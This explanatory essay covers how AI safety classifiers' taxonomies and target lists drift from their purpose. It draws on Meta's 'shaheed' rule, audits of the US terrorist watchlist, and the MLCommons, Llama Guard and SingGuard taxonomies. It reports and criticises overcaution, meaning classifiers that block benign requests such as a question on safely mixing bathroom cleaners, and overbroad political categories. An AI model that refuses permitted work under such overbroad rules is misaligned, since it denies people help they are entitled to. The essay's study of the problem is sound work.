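# Specification drift in the target lists and taxonomies behind AI safety classifiers

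## What an AI safety classifier is told to catch, and how that definition drifts

An AI safety classifier is a model or filter that decides whether a request to an AI system, or the system's output, counts as prohibited content. Companies run such classifiers alongside chatbots, image generators and social media feeds. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes them as a long-standing primary layer of defence for large language models, in addition to training the model to respond safely. In a typical arrangement described in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026), the application sends every pair of prompt and response to the classifier, which returns "safe" or "unsafe", and the application then passes or blocks the pair.

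A classifier's target definition is everything that specifies in advance what counts as unsafe: the categories, policy text, worked examples, and any lists of terms or substances. The set of categories is its taxonomy, and a single item, such as one rule or one named substance, is an entry. Taxonomies can be large; the one built into *SingGuard* (2026), a classifier from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 8 top-level dimensions, 27 categories below them, and more than 80 fine-grained types of risk.

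Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, report that deployed taxonomies typically define a category in one or two sentences, and that small differences in definition can change the rate of flags by an order of magnitude. They also describe a harassment category whose definition starts out in three separate documents: a two-paragraph public description, a workbook of edge-case rulings for human reviewers, and a prompt in the software. The three contradict one another on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance is harassment.

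No outside standard settles disputes of this kind, because there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, as Sandoval and Topcu note. In practice, "safe" means whatever the deployed classifier lets through. An error in the definition is easy to miss because a classifier that applies the definition correctly appears to work.

### From a purpose to a blocked request

In a hypothetical case, someone writes to a household assistant: "I used a vinegar descaler in the bathroom this morning. Can I clean the floor with bleach now?" The classifier blocks the question, though a good answer would tell them to rinse everything and air the room first, because bleach and acids together give off chlorine gas.

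Suppose a company wants to avoid helping anyone poison other people. A policy writer turns that purpose into the rule "Do not assist with producing toxic gases," which is about gases rather than people who mean harm. Under a category called "dangerous chemicals", the writer adds several entries, including "combining household products that release chlorine". An annotator then marks the example question "Which two cleaners should never go together?" as unsafe, because an honest answer names a combination that the entry covers. An engineer trains a model on thousands of such labels. When a user asks a similar question about bathroom cleaners, the model gives it a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The product team has set the threshold for blocking at 0.7, so the user gets a refusal instead of a warning.

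*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the middle of this chain as the traditional content moderation pipeline, in which guidelines inform human annotation and annotation produces the training data. The model is not given the policy itself. As OpenAI explains, the model infers the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Correcting the policy text therefore doesn't change how the model classifies the bathroom question until someone relabels the examples and retrains the model.

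A policy-conditioned classifier, such as SingGuard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, takes the policy text as an input each time it is used. SingGuard's training data pairs the same content with edited rules, so an item's label changes from unsafe to safe when the rule narrows or gains an exemption, and from safe to unsafe when the rule widens. Taking the policy as an input removes two links from the chain, but it doesn't help with the bathroom question as long as the policy text covers it.

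The threshold is also a policy decision, although it seldom appears in the policy. Setting it at 0.9 would let the bathroom question through, along with some requests that the company wanted to stop. Changing the threshold trades false positives against false negatives, but it cannot separate the person with the wet floor from the poisoner if the labels put them in the same class.

### How the definition and the purpose come apart

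Specification drift is a growing gap between what a target definition covers and what it was meant to cover. The definition can become too narrow or too broad for its purpose.

Over-inclusion means covering content that the classifier's purpose does not require it to catch, such as a question about cleaning a bathroom. A sensible team could easily make this mistake. Suppose the rule starts with chemical weapons. After an alarming news story, somebody adds toxic gases in general. Then a reviewer who is unsure about a question on drain cleaner adds "hazardous household products". Each person has a decent reason for a small expansion, but nobody considers the effect on ordinary questions about cleaning.

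The psychologist Nick Haslam uses the term "concept creep" for something close to this, the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. He separates vertical creep, towards milder cases, from horizontal creep, towards new kinds of cases. In the chemicals rule, going from lethal gases to fumes that sting the eyes would be vertical, and going from making a gas to storing or throwing away the bottles would be horizontal. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the word "safety" has crept both ways in discussions of AI, and they decline to say whether this is progress. That reticence seems right for classifiers too, because a definition ought to widen when its purpose does. If the company decides that it also wants to prevent accidents at home, it ought to widen the definition, though it would then need a careful answer to the bathroom question.

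Omission is the failure to cover something that the list's purpose calls for. Suppose the list names the common cleaners, a new pool disinfectant comes on sale, and nobody adds it. Someone who asks how to use its fumes to drive a neighbour out of a flat gets a helpful reply. Policy-conditioned classifiers have this weakness built in. *SingGuard*, for example, ties each verdict to the active policy, so it may label a risk outside that policy as safe. Omissions also draw fewer complaints than refusals, because people rarely object to getting an answer.

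A stale entry was justified when someone added it but no longer is. Suppose the list names one brand of drain cleaner because it reacted dangerously with bleach. The manufacturer changes the formula, but the entry stays, and the classifier keeps blocking questions about a product that no longer poses that risk. This looks the same as over-inclusion unless you know the entry's history. The fix is different, though, because better wording at the start would not have prevented the problem, while a review date and someone assigned to recheck the entry might have.

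One list can have all of these problems at once. The total number of flags is then a poor guide to how well the classifier works, because it may hold steady for years while the classifier wrongly blocks more questions about floors and misses more dangerous ones.

### When the classifier obeys and the rule is wrong

The refusal in the bathroom case is a definition error, meaning a wrong decision that correctly follows the written definition. If the same classifier blocked a question about bleaching hair, which no entry covers, the user would see the same refusal, but it would be a classifier error because the model failed to follow the definition.

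Meta's ban on praising dangerous people also caught posts that didn't praise them. The company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a list of dangerous people and organisations, based partly on US government lists, and for years it prohibited praise of anyone on it. Meta treated every use of "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", to refer to a listed person as praise and removed the post, even if it was news reporting. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, examined the rule at the company's request in *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024). According to Meta, the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Yet people also use it for victims of accidents and terrorist attacks, and as a first name. The Board gives the example of a resident who complains about the state of a local road named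 after a listed person. The rule required moderators to remove that complaint, even though it didn't praise the person.

The Board found that the rule led to two kinds of over-enforcement. The first kind was definition errors, in which posts used “shaheed” without praising anyone but still violated the policy because Meta presumed that the word is always praise. In the second kind, posts used the word about people who were not on the list, so removing them was a mistake under Meta's own rule. When a machine makes that mistake, it is a classifier error, but the Board held the rule partly responsible because a categorical rule discourages anyone from looking at context. The two kinds of error are therefore related, and they can also reinforce each other through training. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), its published reply to the Board, confirms that reviewers'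 labels train its classifiers, so a reviewer who correctly applies a bad rule passes it on to the next model.

The rule was partly flawed from early on. Meta's public example of prohibited praise called a convicted terrorist a "martyr", and the Arabic version translated the word. The problem then seems to have grown. A review that Meta began in 2020 found that in some instances the term had become disconnected from praise, but the company could not agree on a new approach and kept the old one. Meta finally addressed the problem in July 2024 when, after testing revised guidance on a sample of real posts, it committed to removing posts that use the term only if they break another rule or contain one of three signals of violence, such as a picture of a weapon.

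Retraining could not have done this. Sandoval and Topcu write Y for the classifier's verdict on an item and Y* for the verdict that an annotator or a language model reaches by applying the written policy to it. They define adherence as the probability that Y = Y* across the traffic, which does not take the policy's purpose into account. If P is the verdict that the purpose calls for, a definition error is an item on which Y = Y* but Y* ≠ P. Retraining brings Y closer to Y* but does not bring Y* closer to P, because the retraining labels are themselves Y*.

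On items where the policy is wrong, a classifier that follows it more closely makes more wrong decisions, because there are only two possible verdicts and any departure from the policy gives the right one. A badly trained model might let the bathroom question through by luck, but the same model retrained on careful labels will block it every time.

The tools for correcting classifier error are fairly good. Sandoval and Topcu attached probes, small statistical models that read a classifier's internal state, to three classifiers. The probes estimated whether each verdict conflicted with the written policy, and the system reversed the verdicts they flagged. Adherence to the policy rose in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, in the best case from 0.787 to 0.920, and the method caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed.

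The paper also adds a clause to the policy that makes it a violation for an assistant merely to agree to help with a harmful request. Two of the classifiers had not been trained on any such clause. On one dataset, their detection rate was about twelve percentage points lower for these violations than for the kinds they were trained on, and the probes cut that gap to less than two points. The probes would presumably have enforced a bad clause just as well. The paper says explicitly that its gains are in agreement with Y*.

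In 2018, DeepMind researchers drew a related distinction between the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour), as Analytics India Magazine reported. Definition errors arise between the wishes and the blueprint, and classifier errors arise between the blueprint and the behaviour. Sorting real mistakes into these two types requires a methodical audit.

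### Concept drift and model drift

Engineers who run classifiers already watch for drift, but mostly for kinds other than specification drift. One is concept drift, in which the right answer changes because the world does. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) formally defines it as a difference between two points in time in p(X, y), the joint distribution of inputs X and answers y. A change in p(y|X), the answer for a given input, is "real" drift, as when a manufacturer reformulates its drain cleaner and the right answer to a question about mixing it with bleach changes. A change in p(X), the mix of inputs, is "virtual" drift, as when spring cleaning doubles the number of questions about bleach.

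Concept drift can cause specification drift, since an entry that nobody updates becomes outdated as the world changes. But a definition can also drift when the world hasn't changed, for example when a cautious reviewer adds three words to it. A monitor for concept drift will probably miss this because a safety classifier's labels, y, usually come from people or models who apply the written definition. A rule that no longer serves its purpose keeps producing the same labels for the same inputs, so p(y|X) does not change and the monitor detects nothing.

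The opposite confusion can arise when an editor rewrites a rule. The labels change overnight, and the statistics show real drift even though nothing else has changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports that most existing definitions count any change in the joint distribution as concept drift, and proposes sorting drift by its cause instead.

In model drift, the model underlying a classifier changes while the world and the definition stay the same. Some classifiers work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a larger language model uses to represent text, and developers sometimes update that larger model. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated the effect. They trained simple toxicity classifiers on embeddings from a balanced set of 10,000 online comments, then perturbed the embeddings without changing the classifiers. ROC-AUC,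 the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. Average confidence dropped by only 14%, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with high confidence, so tracking confidence would have revealed little of the decline.

The disturbance may have been larger than Sahoo and colleagues report. They put it at about one degree of angle, but their formula for random noise adds noise to each of the embedding's 896 dimensions. At the stated size of 0.02 per dimension, the total comes to about 0.6 of the embedding's length, or some 30 degrees. They also concede that real model updates may behave differently from their simulation. The experiment is decent evidence that such a classifier can break without outward signs, but weak evidence of how small a disturbance can break it. They propose retraining the classifier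 with every update of the underlying model, which is reasonable here because the policy text did not cause the failure.

### An unsettled term, and where the evidence is

"Specification drift" is not yet a settled name for a definition that moves away from its purpose. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) uses it for something close to the reverse, a deployed system that departs from a fixed specification. When the system moved to a new development environment, three of its six specified AI personas disappeared and three unspecified ones replaced them. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) uses "silent drift" for a similar problem in software engineering, where developers change the code and put off updating the document that describes it. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* points out that "specification" itself has more than one use in machine learning. The Oversight Board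 did not use the term "specification drift", and wrote instead of an "overbroad" approach and of designations that no longer meet Meta's criteria.

After the Hamas-led attack of October 2023, the Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts in connection with "shaheed", and only two of them supported Hamas. The sample could include only posts that Meta had left up, so it does not show what share of removals were wrong. Meta agreed to audit its list, which is not public, for entries that no longer qualify. It declined to publish even the number of entries added and removed, saying such figures could mislead without the full list. It also does not intend to share its assessments of the classifiers' accuracy.

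A much fuller record exists for a different kind of list, the US government's consolidated watchlist of known or suspected terrorists, which the FBI's Threat Screening Center keeps. Each entry is a person's record rather than a category of text, so the comparison with classifiers fails at several points. But official investigators checked individual entries against the reasons for listing and published their counts.

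## What investigators found when they checked the terrorist watchlist

Until 2004, US federal agencies kept at least a dozen separate terrorist watchlists. In March of that year the FBI's new screening centre, now called the Threat Screening Center, merged them into one. Border officers, visa officials and traffic police can now all check a name against the same records, so an error in one record can affect all of their checks.

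### How a name gets on the list

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps for adding someone to the watchlist in *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025). An intelligence or law enforcement agency first nominates the person. If the suspected link is to international terrorism, the nomination goes to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a larger, classified database. That database held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. Purely domestic cases go through the FBI alone. Reviewers at either agency check the nomination and pass it to the Threat Screening Center, whose staff review it again and make the final decision.

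The agency needs reasonable suspicion to list someone as a known or suspected terrorist. GAO gives the current wording in a second report, also titled *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026). The agency must have information that it can put into words and that, considered with all the circumstances, makes it reasonable to suspect that the person is engaging in terrorism, has done so, or intends to. Preparing for or aiding terrorism also counts. The wording sets no time limit on past conduct, so old information can support a listing until somebody decides it no longer does.

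Some parts of the list have their own criteria. The No Fly List, which bars people from boarding any flight to, from or over the United States, is limited to those who meet the reasonable-suspicion standard and also pose one of several specified threats of violence. A subset called "exceptions" contains people who do not meet that standard but have some connection to a known or suspected terrorist. A US citizen in that subset may lose access to quicker airport screening.

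The Center then sends the relevant parts of the list to other agencies. When a police officer runs a driver's name through the FBI's national crime database and the name resembles one on the list, the officer gets an instruction to call the Center, where staff work out whether the driver is the listed person.

Such a stop can result from two different mistakes. If the driver merely shares a name with a suspect, the mistake is in the matching and resembles a classifier error. If the driver is the listed person but should have been taken off the list years ago, the mistake is in the list and resembles a definition error. The Center logged more than 99,000 calls between December 2003 and May 2007, according to a 2007 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Staff confirmed a match in 53.4% of them and ruled one out in 43.4%. The 53.4% figure is some evidence that the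 list helps officers identify the people on it. But it measures only the matching, because a call about someone who no longer belongs on the list still counts as a confirmed match.

At the time of the audits, FBI policy required agents to nominate every subject of an international terrorism investigation to the watchlist. This included subjects of preliminary investigations, which exist to find out whether the person has any link to terrorism. Agents generally had to request removal when the case closed. An open case was thus a proxy for suspicion, much as "toxic gases" was a proxy for poisoning in the bathroom example. Such a proxy can be too broad, but it has the practical advantage that an auditor can check it against a file.

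### Errors that survived the quality checks

For the 2007 audit, the Inspector General's staff tested 105 records that had passed the Center's routine quality checks and found that 38% still contained errors or inconsistencies. In 35 records, identifying details differed between the watchlist and another agency's database. Seven records had not reached all the screening systems that should have received them, and five carried the wrong instructions for handling the person. Some records evidently had more than one fault.

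This test checked whether details matched across databases, not whether the people belonged on the list. A wrong detail can still do harm by letting a suspect through or getting a stranger stopped.

The auditors also watched the Center's analysts at work. Some analysts read every document behind a record while others relied on a summary. The analysts' written procedures, last revised in August 2005, did not specify which fields to compare or what to do when they found a mistake. Analysts had only a few days of training before working alone, and the Center had no regular way of evaluating their work.

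A more careful review went much better. In July 2006 a committee of the Homeland Security Council, a White House body, issued guidance on applying the No Fly List criteria correctly. The Center's staff then reviewed all 71,872 records on the list and concluded by the end of January 2007 that it should have 34,230. The auditors tested 15 of the reviewed records and found no errors. Fifteen is a small sample, but if this review had also left errors in 38% of records, the chance of drawing 15 clean ones at random would have been less than one in a thousand.

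The size of the cut to the No Fly List matters more than the clean sample. The staff recommended moving 22,412 records to the Selectee List, whose members can fly after extra screening, and found that another 5,086 belonged on neither list. Together these made up more than a third of the original No Fly List. The committee's guidance explained how to apply the criteria, so many of these people were presumably on the wrong list because nominators had read the criteria too broadly, though some may once have qualified. Comparing databases would not have revealed either problem, because they could all wrongly list the same person as barred from flying.

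In September 2006 the Center's staff found 2,682 records in its database that were not being sent to any screening agency. Working with the National Counterterrorism Center, they determined that 2,118 of these should not have been on the list. Among the remaining 564, they found eight that the government had failed to watchlist properly and that needed a new nomination. The unnecessary records had probably done little harm, because no officer at a border or roadside could see them, but the Center had no process for regularly reviewing its database.

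The database was also growing quickly, from 150,000 records in April 2004 to 724,442 in April 2007. Officials expected to finish a record-by-record review by the end of 2007 and said they had already reviewed more than 670,000 records. The auditors doubted both claims because the count could include the same record several times and many of the reviews were the routine kind that had missed so many problems. Staff were also finding problems faster than the agencies that had supplied the records were resolving them, and the backlog rose from 177 in November 2006 to 2,514 in March 2007.

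### Following the FBI's cases from opening to closing

For *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), the Inspector General's auditors started from investigations because testing records already on a list is a poor way to find people missing from it. They read the physical case files for 216 terrorism investigations that the FBI's offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis had opened or closed between October 2005 and March 2008, and compared them with the watchlist paperwork. Separately, they analysed a list of 68,669 watchlist identities attributed to the FBI.

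| What the auditors looked for | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a subject whom the FBI never nominated | 32 of 216 | 15% |
| Cases in which the first nomination was late | 74 of 95 | 78% |
| Cases in which the agent did not add a newly found identifier, such as a passport number | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Closed cases in which the FBI removed the subject late | 61 of 85 | 72% |
| Closed cases in which the FBI left the subject on the list against its own policy | 7 of 85 | 8% |
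| Identities without a current terrorism case designation | nearly 24,000 of 68,669 | 35% |

Some of these percentages are much more reliable than others. The 67% is based on only the 12 cases, out of 56 open cases examined, in which the auditors found new identifiers. Even if those 12 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 35% and 90%. The 72% depends on the auditors' choice of deadline. The FBI had set no time limit for agents to submit removals, so the auditors applied the ten working days it allowed for nominations. Still, these removals took 60 days on average, which is slow by most standards. All the case files came from three field offices, which may not be typical of the rest.

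The missing nominations are a clearer failure, because FBI policy required them. Many agents on domestic cases did not know that the requirement applied to them. Others told the auditors that they had lacked enough information to nominate anyone, although their own files appeared to contain enough, and one had forgotten the paperwork. In at least three cases, people entered the United States whose names matched subjects the FBI had not yet listed. The 15% figure measures omissions against FBI policy, not the share of dangerous people missing from the list, because some subjects of investigations turn out to have no link to terrorism.

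Agents who failed to add new identifiers often did not know what the list was for. Many did not know that it fed other agencies' databases, so they did not see how a new passport number could help a border officer recognise a suspect or clear somebody else. Agents also disagreed about whether to send the removal form when they asked to close a case or only after headquarters approved. Some treated it as a low priority. Screeners had 13 encounters with nine people in the late-removal group while those people were on the list unnecessarily, and at least six of the encounters delayed someone's travel.

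Many of the records behind the 35% in the last row of the table carried case codes that the FBI had stopped using. An outdated code might mean that the case was long over or only that nobody had updated the label, so the 35% is not an error rate. The auditors checked all 101 people with such records at the three field offices. The FBI was still investigating 39 of them or could otherwise justify keeping them on the list. For 59 others, it had closed the case or could give no justification, and it removed them. Those 59 had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days (about three years) after their cases closed. Two of them were dead, and screeners had encountered ten of them a total of 49 times.

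At headquarters, the auditors checked 39 similar records. In 31 of them, the case had closed or the FBI could not determine why the person was on the watchlist. If the field offices' proportion held for all records without a current designation, about 14,000 identities, or a fifth of those attributed to the FBI, would have been stale. Three offices are a small sample for that estimate, but the headquarters results do not suggest it is too high.

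A fifth is well above the 8% that the auditors found among the 85 closed cases, probably because this check started from the list. The closed cases were recent, and in most of them somebody had eventually sent in the form. Working back from the list, the auditors found cases that had ended years earlier without the removal ever happening. An audit of only recent cases would have made the problem look much smaller.

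### Entries with no case behind them

Some records were never based on an FBI investigation, so there was no case whose closing would prompt anyone to remove them. The largest group was military detainees from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. One official estimated that the FBI's fingerprint division had nominated roughly 50,000 of them since 2002. The division's officials did not consider these FBI nominations. In their view, the Defense Department decided who was a terrorist by its own criteria, and they only forwarded the names.

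Officials at the National Counterterrorism Center, who received the names, worried about how little information came with them and about who owned the records. The fingerprint division had no active process for updating or removing them. In October 2008, after the auditors began asking questions, the division and the Defense Department agreed that the department would submit its own nominations and the FBI would review the old ones.

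Other routes had similar gaps. Fingerprints that FBI hostage rescue teams and other specialist teams collected abroad led to more than 2,800 nominations. Rescue team officials told the auditors they had not known about these nominations. FBI representatives abroad passed on names from host governments, and for some countries the FBI did little or no analysis of its own. Between 2006 and 2008 the FBI also nominated at least 73 people through intelligence reports, and it had no process for removing them either. At least one of those reports was an attempt to put the subject of a closed investigation back on the list, which FBI policy prohibited.

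Records that arrived without a reason were harder to correct than the ones agents had forgotten to remove. When a case closes, a reviewer can see that the reason for the entry no longer applies. Without a recorded reason, the reviewer has nothing to compare with the person's present circumstances, and the easiest thing is to leave the entry alone.

### What later reviews found

The Inspector General's office reviewed the watchlist again in 2014 and found that the FBI had improved its management of nominations. Meanwhile, the list had kept growing. It covered about 400,000 people in September 2008. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency unrelated to Meta's Oversight Board, put the number at more than one million, including about 6,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.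 Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service give about two million for the end of 2023. Part of that gap may come from counting identities instead of people, since each listed person had just over two records on average in 2008.

The privacy board criticised the list's standard for "current" information as vague. It also found that agencies had no set schedule for general reviews of their records and prioritised new information over old. This approach is understandable in counterterrorism, where a new report may concern an imminent attack. But it means that entries can go unreviewed indefinitely if no new information about them arrives, and those are the entries most likely to be out of date.

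GAO found related gaps in a review of how the list treats US persons, meaning citizens, nationals and permanent residents. GAO describes three ways someone can remain on the list in error. The original information may turn out to be false, officials may have put an innocent traveller's details into a suspect's record, or the person's circumstances may have changed, for instance because they cut ties with a suspect. Only a change of circumstances makes an entry out of date, but all three kinds of error persist until someone reviews the record.

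In March 2025 GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies. It asked the National Counterterrorism Center to create an annual review of its nominations of US persons, and to set time frames for removing or correcting their records. The Threat Screening Center already had time frames for a biannual review of US persons, but GAO asked it to start monitoring whether it met them. Several other recommendations concerned redress, the procedure for people who believe the list has caused them trouble.

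The agencies agreed with the recommendations. By August 2025 they had fully carried out one of the 24, which called for an office in the Department of Homeland Security to monitor how quickly it dealt with redress inquiries. Five months is a short time for changes that several agencies must make together, so the low count is little evidence of unwillingness. The age of the advice is a better reason for concern. In 2009 the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General had already told the FBI to periodically review the records of people who stayed on the list after their cases closed.

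A January 2026 GAO report covers police who encounter people on the watchlist on the road. GAO held 26 interviews with local and state law enforcement officials, mainly in California, Michigan, Texas and Virginia. In 12 of the interviews, officials said that officers did not consistently report possible matches when they should have. GAO chose the states partly for their high numbers of reported encounters, and it cautions that the interviews do not represent the country. Police in all 50 states did report confirmed matches between 2019 and 2024.

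If an officer doesn't call the Center, it misses information that might correct or update the record. The officer also doesn't learn whether the driver is someone else with a similar name, as was the case in more than four in ten calls up to 2007. The FBI accepted GAO's recommendations to find out how consistently police report encounters, plan its outreach to them better, and check what states teach about the watchlist.

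### How far the comparison with classifiers goes

The US government generally refuses to confirm or deny that someone is on the watchlist, because a suspect who knew might change their behaviour or destroy evidence. An AI company may keep a list of blocked terms private for much the same reason. In both cases, secrecy prevents the people with the strongest motive to find a mistake from looking for it. Someone who gets a refusal about bathroom cleaners at least knows that something has gone wrong, but a visa applicant may never learn that a screener checked them against the list.

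The watchlist and classifier taxonomies also both have many contributors. The rescue teams supplied names without knowing it, and annotators can likewise shape a classifier's category unknowingly when they settle a hard case that the policy writer never considered. The harassment category that began in three contradictory documents had the same ownership problem as the military detainees' records. When nobody in particular owns an entry, everyone can reasonably assume that somebody else is maintaining it.

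People who maintain such lists also tend to expect more blame for a missing entry than for a wrong one. In the 2007 audit, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General warned that even one omission could have "enormous consequences". The FBI's rules reflected that priority, giving agents ten working days to nominate a subject, or 24 hours for the No Fly List, but for years setting no deadline for removing one. Staff at an AI company have a similar reason to add entries and leave them there, because a single answer that helped a poisoner could bring the company more blame than thousands of unhelpful replies about cleaning products.

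FBI agents failed to add subjects to the watchlist in 15% of the sampled cases, while at least two dead people remained on it. Keeping doubtful entries as a precaution did not protect against these omissions.

The percentages do not apply to classifiers, because a mistake in a watchlist entry affects one person and perhaps a few others with similar names, whereas a bad category in a taxonomy affects everyone who asks about its subject, including people whose questions nobody anticipated when the company drafted it. If a fifth of a watchlist is stale, about a fifth of the people on it are there without good reason. If one category in 80 is wrong, the share of wrong refusals might be almost nothing or more than half, depending on how many people ask about that subject.

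Omissions are probably harder to find in a classifier's definition than in the watchlist. The auditors could count missing names because the FBI's case files were an independent record of who should have been on the list. No comparable record contains every dangerous question people might ask an AI system, so a company can check its definition only against dangers someone has already thought of.

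A classifier's target list is usually easier to review than the watchlist because it is much smaller. Officials at the Threat Screening Center at one point expected their record-by-record review to last until 2012. A few people could read all of the 80 or so fine-grained risk types in a taxonomy like SingGuard's in an afternoon and spend the rest of the week debating the doubtful ones. Long lists of terms or substances would take more time, but few are likely to approach a million entries.

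A company can also rerun a classifier on stored requests from its users. In 2009 the auditors did a limited version of this by comparing border records with the names of people the FBI had listed late. They found that nine people with matching names had tried to cross the border at least ten times before the listing. A company can test a whole definition by, for example, deleting the entry on household products, rerunning last month's requests, and reading the ones the classifier would now let through. Someone still has to judge whether each new decision is better than the old one, and the stored requests will not include questions that people stopped asking because they had learned to expect a refusal.

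## Writing a category and deciding what goes into it

The rule against "producing toxic gases" was wrong before anyone labelled an example or trained a model on it. A safer start is a one-sentence description of who gets hurt and how, such as "someone uses the assistant's help to expose another person to a poisonous gas". Anyone adding to the category later can check the addition against that sentence.

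### From a harm to an entry

The rule should describe something the assistant might do, as "Do not help anyone expose a person to toxic gas" does. "Toxic gases" only names a subject, so it covers a poisoner and a chemistry teacher equally. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a classifier for Russian and English text whose policy uses verbs to draw this distinction. Under that policy, neutral legal, medical, educational and news content is safe unless it "enables/instructs/recruits/promotes/finances/conceals harm".

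The next step is to add examples of permitted and prohibited requests, which should be close to the line between the two. The bathroom question is a good example of a permitted request, but a cake recipe is useless because nobody would have blocked it. For one of their test sets, Oblakov and colleagues matched harmful Russian prompts with harmless ones on the same subject, pairing fascism with the history of fascism and drugs with pharmacology. Pairs like these show in which categories a classifier flags harmless requests about a subject along with harmful ones. The classifier flagged none of the 110 harmless requests in the drugs category, but about 27 of the 110 in the weapons category.

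Writing out both sides of a category can also expose gaps in the rule. *AILuminate* (2025) presents a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics, and lists what is acceptable and unacceptable in each category. Under defamation, a damaging falsehood about a living person is unacceptable, and one about somebody who has been dead for at least 25 years is acceptable. Neither side covers a falsehood about somebody who died ten years ago, a gap few people would have noticed if they had read only the prohibition.

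An entry also needs evidence. Adding someone to the terrorist watchlist requires reasonable suspicion, and GAO notes that the record must also contain enough identifying detail for a screener to recognise the person. For classifiers, there should likewise be some reason to think the harm happens, and the wording should be precise enough for a stranger to recognise a case of it. The reason might be an incident report, or a test in which a model's answer gave real help to someone with bad intentions. For harms as grave as a chemical attack, a specialist's written argument ought to be enough, because it would be perverse to wait for an incident.

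Finally, proposing an entry and approving it should be separate jobs, as on the watchlist. This is easy for a company to arrange. Anyone may propose an entry, including an annotator who has just come across an unusual case, and one named person who knows the subject approves it and becomes its owner.

The entry record keeps all of this in one place, and it is easiest to illustrate with an uncontroversial rule. Suppose a city park runs a chatbot for visitors, and the wardens want it to stop encouraging people to feed bread to the ducks.

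| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Entry | Feeding bread to the ducks at Mill Pond |
| Harm to prevent | Ducks fall ill, and leftover bread fouls the water |
| Rule | Do not encourage or help a visitor to feed bread to the ducks |
| Example inside the rule | "Which bread do the ducks like best?" |
| Examples outside the rule | "What do ducks eat?" and "My son dropped his sandwich in the pond. Will the ducks be all right?" |
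| Evidence | Wardens' log for April to June 2026, with rotting bread on 31 days |
| Origin of the wording | Written for this chatbot, not copied from another list |
| Proposed by | A pond warden |
| Owner, who approved it | Head of visitor services |
| Date added | 6 July 2026 |
| Next review | 6 July 2027, or sooner if the park fences off the pond |

The dropped sandwich is probably the most useful example in the record, because anyone who later proposes widening the rule to "food and wildlife" will have to explain what should happen to the worried parent. The origin of the wording also matters, since several of the failures below began with a list written for another job.

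### What current taxonomies contain

The MLCommons taxonomy behind *AILuminate* has 12 hazard categories. Five are physical, such as violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and five are nonphysical, such as privacy and hate. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", meaning an organisation can leave them out where such content does no harm. The crime categories share a rule that a response may describe a crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it.

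*AILuminate* adds guidance for hard cases. Annotators should assume benign intent when a case is ambiguous. Common knowledge is acceptable unless the user shows malice, but a plan of action assembled from scattered public facts does not count as common knowledge. The bathroom question would pass easily because most bottles of bleach carry the warning. The weakest definition is for intellectual property. It describes unacceptable responses as those that "may violate the intellectual property rights of some party", which adds almost nothing to the category's name.

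Meta built its Llama Guard classifiers on the same taxonomy. According to Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B*, that version has 14 categories, comprising 13 MLCommons hazards and one for abuse of code interpreters (tools that let a model run programs). It has 13 hazards because Meta started from an earlier draft of the taxonomy, in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. MLCommons has since merged elections into specialised advice. NVIDIA describes Llama Guard 4 as based on the MLCommons taxonomy too, but its category list still includes elections as a separate category.

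Most categories in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* consist of a sentence and perhaps a few examples, with no description of acceptable content. Under the violent crimes category, models should not create content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" such crimes. "Excuses" is arguably wider than "endorse", the word in the MLCommons version, because an essay on why a jury acquitted a woman who killed her abuser could excuse the killing without endorsing it. Developers can replace Meta's descriptions with their own, so they have good reason to read the originals first.

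SingGuard's taxonomy is longer, and most of its items are short phrases with no description of what is permitted. It has 8 dimensions and 27 categories, but one of each is "benign", which leaves 7 dimensions and 26 categories of risk. Five of those categories are political. They include "malicious caricature" of officials, advocacy of fundamental change to a political system, and "nihilistic" accounts of sensitive historical events. Elsewhere the taxonomy lists "spreading supernatural fear and superstition", which would cover many ghost stories if read literally.

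Summarising made one of these categories even wider. The detailed taxonomy in *SingGuard* has an entry for "subversive political advocacy", but the classifier's default prompt has only "political advocacy". Taken literally, the shorter version covers a leaflet for a mayoral candidate. Dropping "subversive" removed the category's limit, perhaps unintentionally, since editors tend to cut adjectives when they shorten a definition to fit a prompt.

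Oblakov and colleagues are unusually frank that their taxonomy "encodes one deployment policy" and makes no claim about harm in general. They call categories such as politics and religion normative, and treat what counts as unsafe within them as a product decision. They advise anyone with a different policy to relabel the data and retune the model. This is good advice, but a hurried developer could easily miss it because the model's standard template supplies the policy automatically and silently discards any system message the developer writes.

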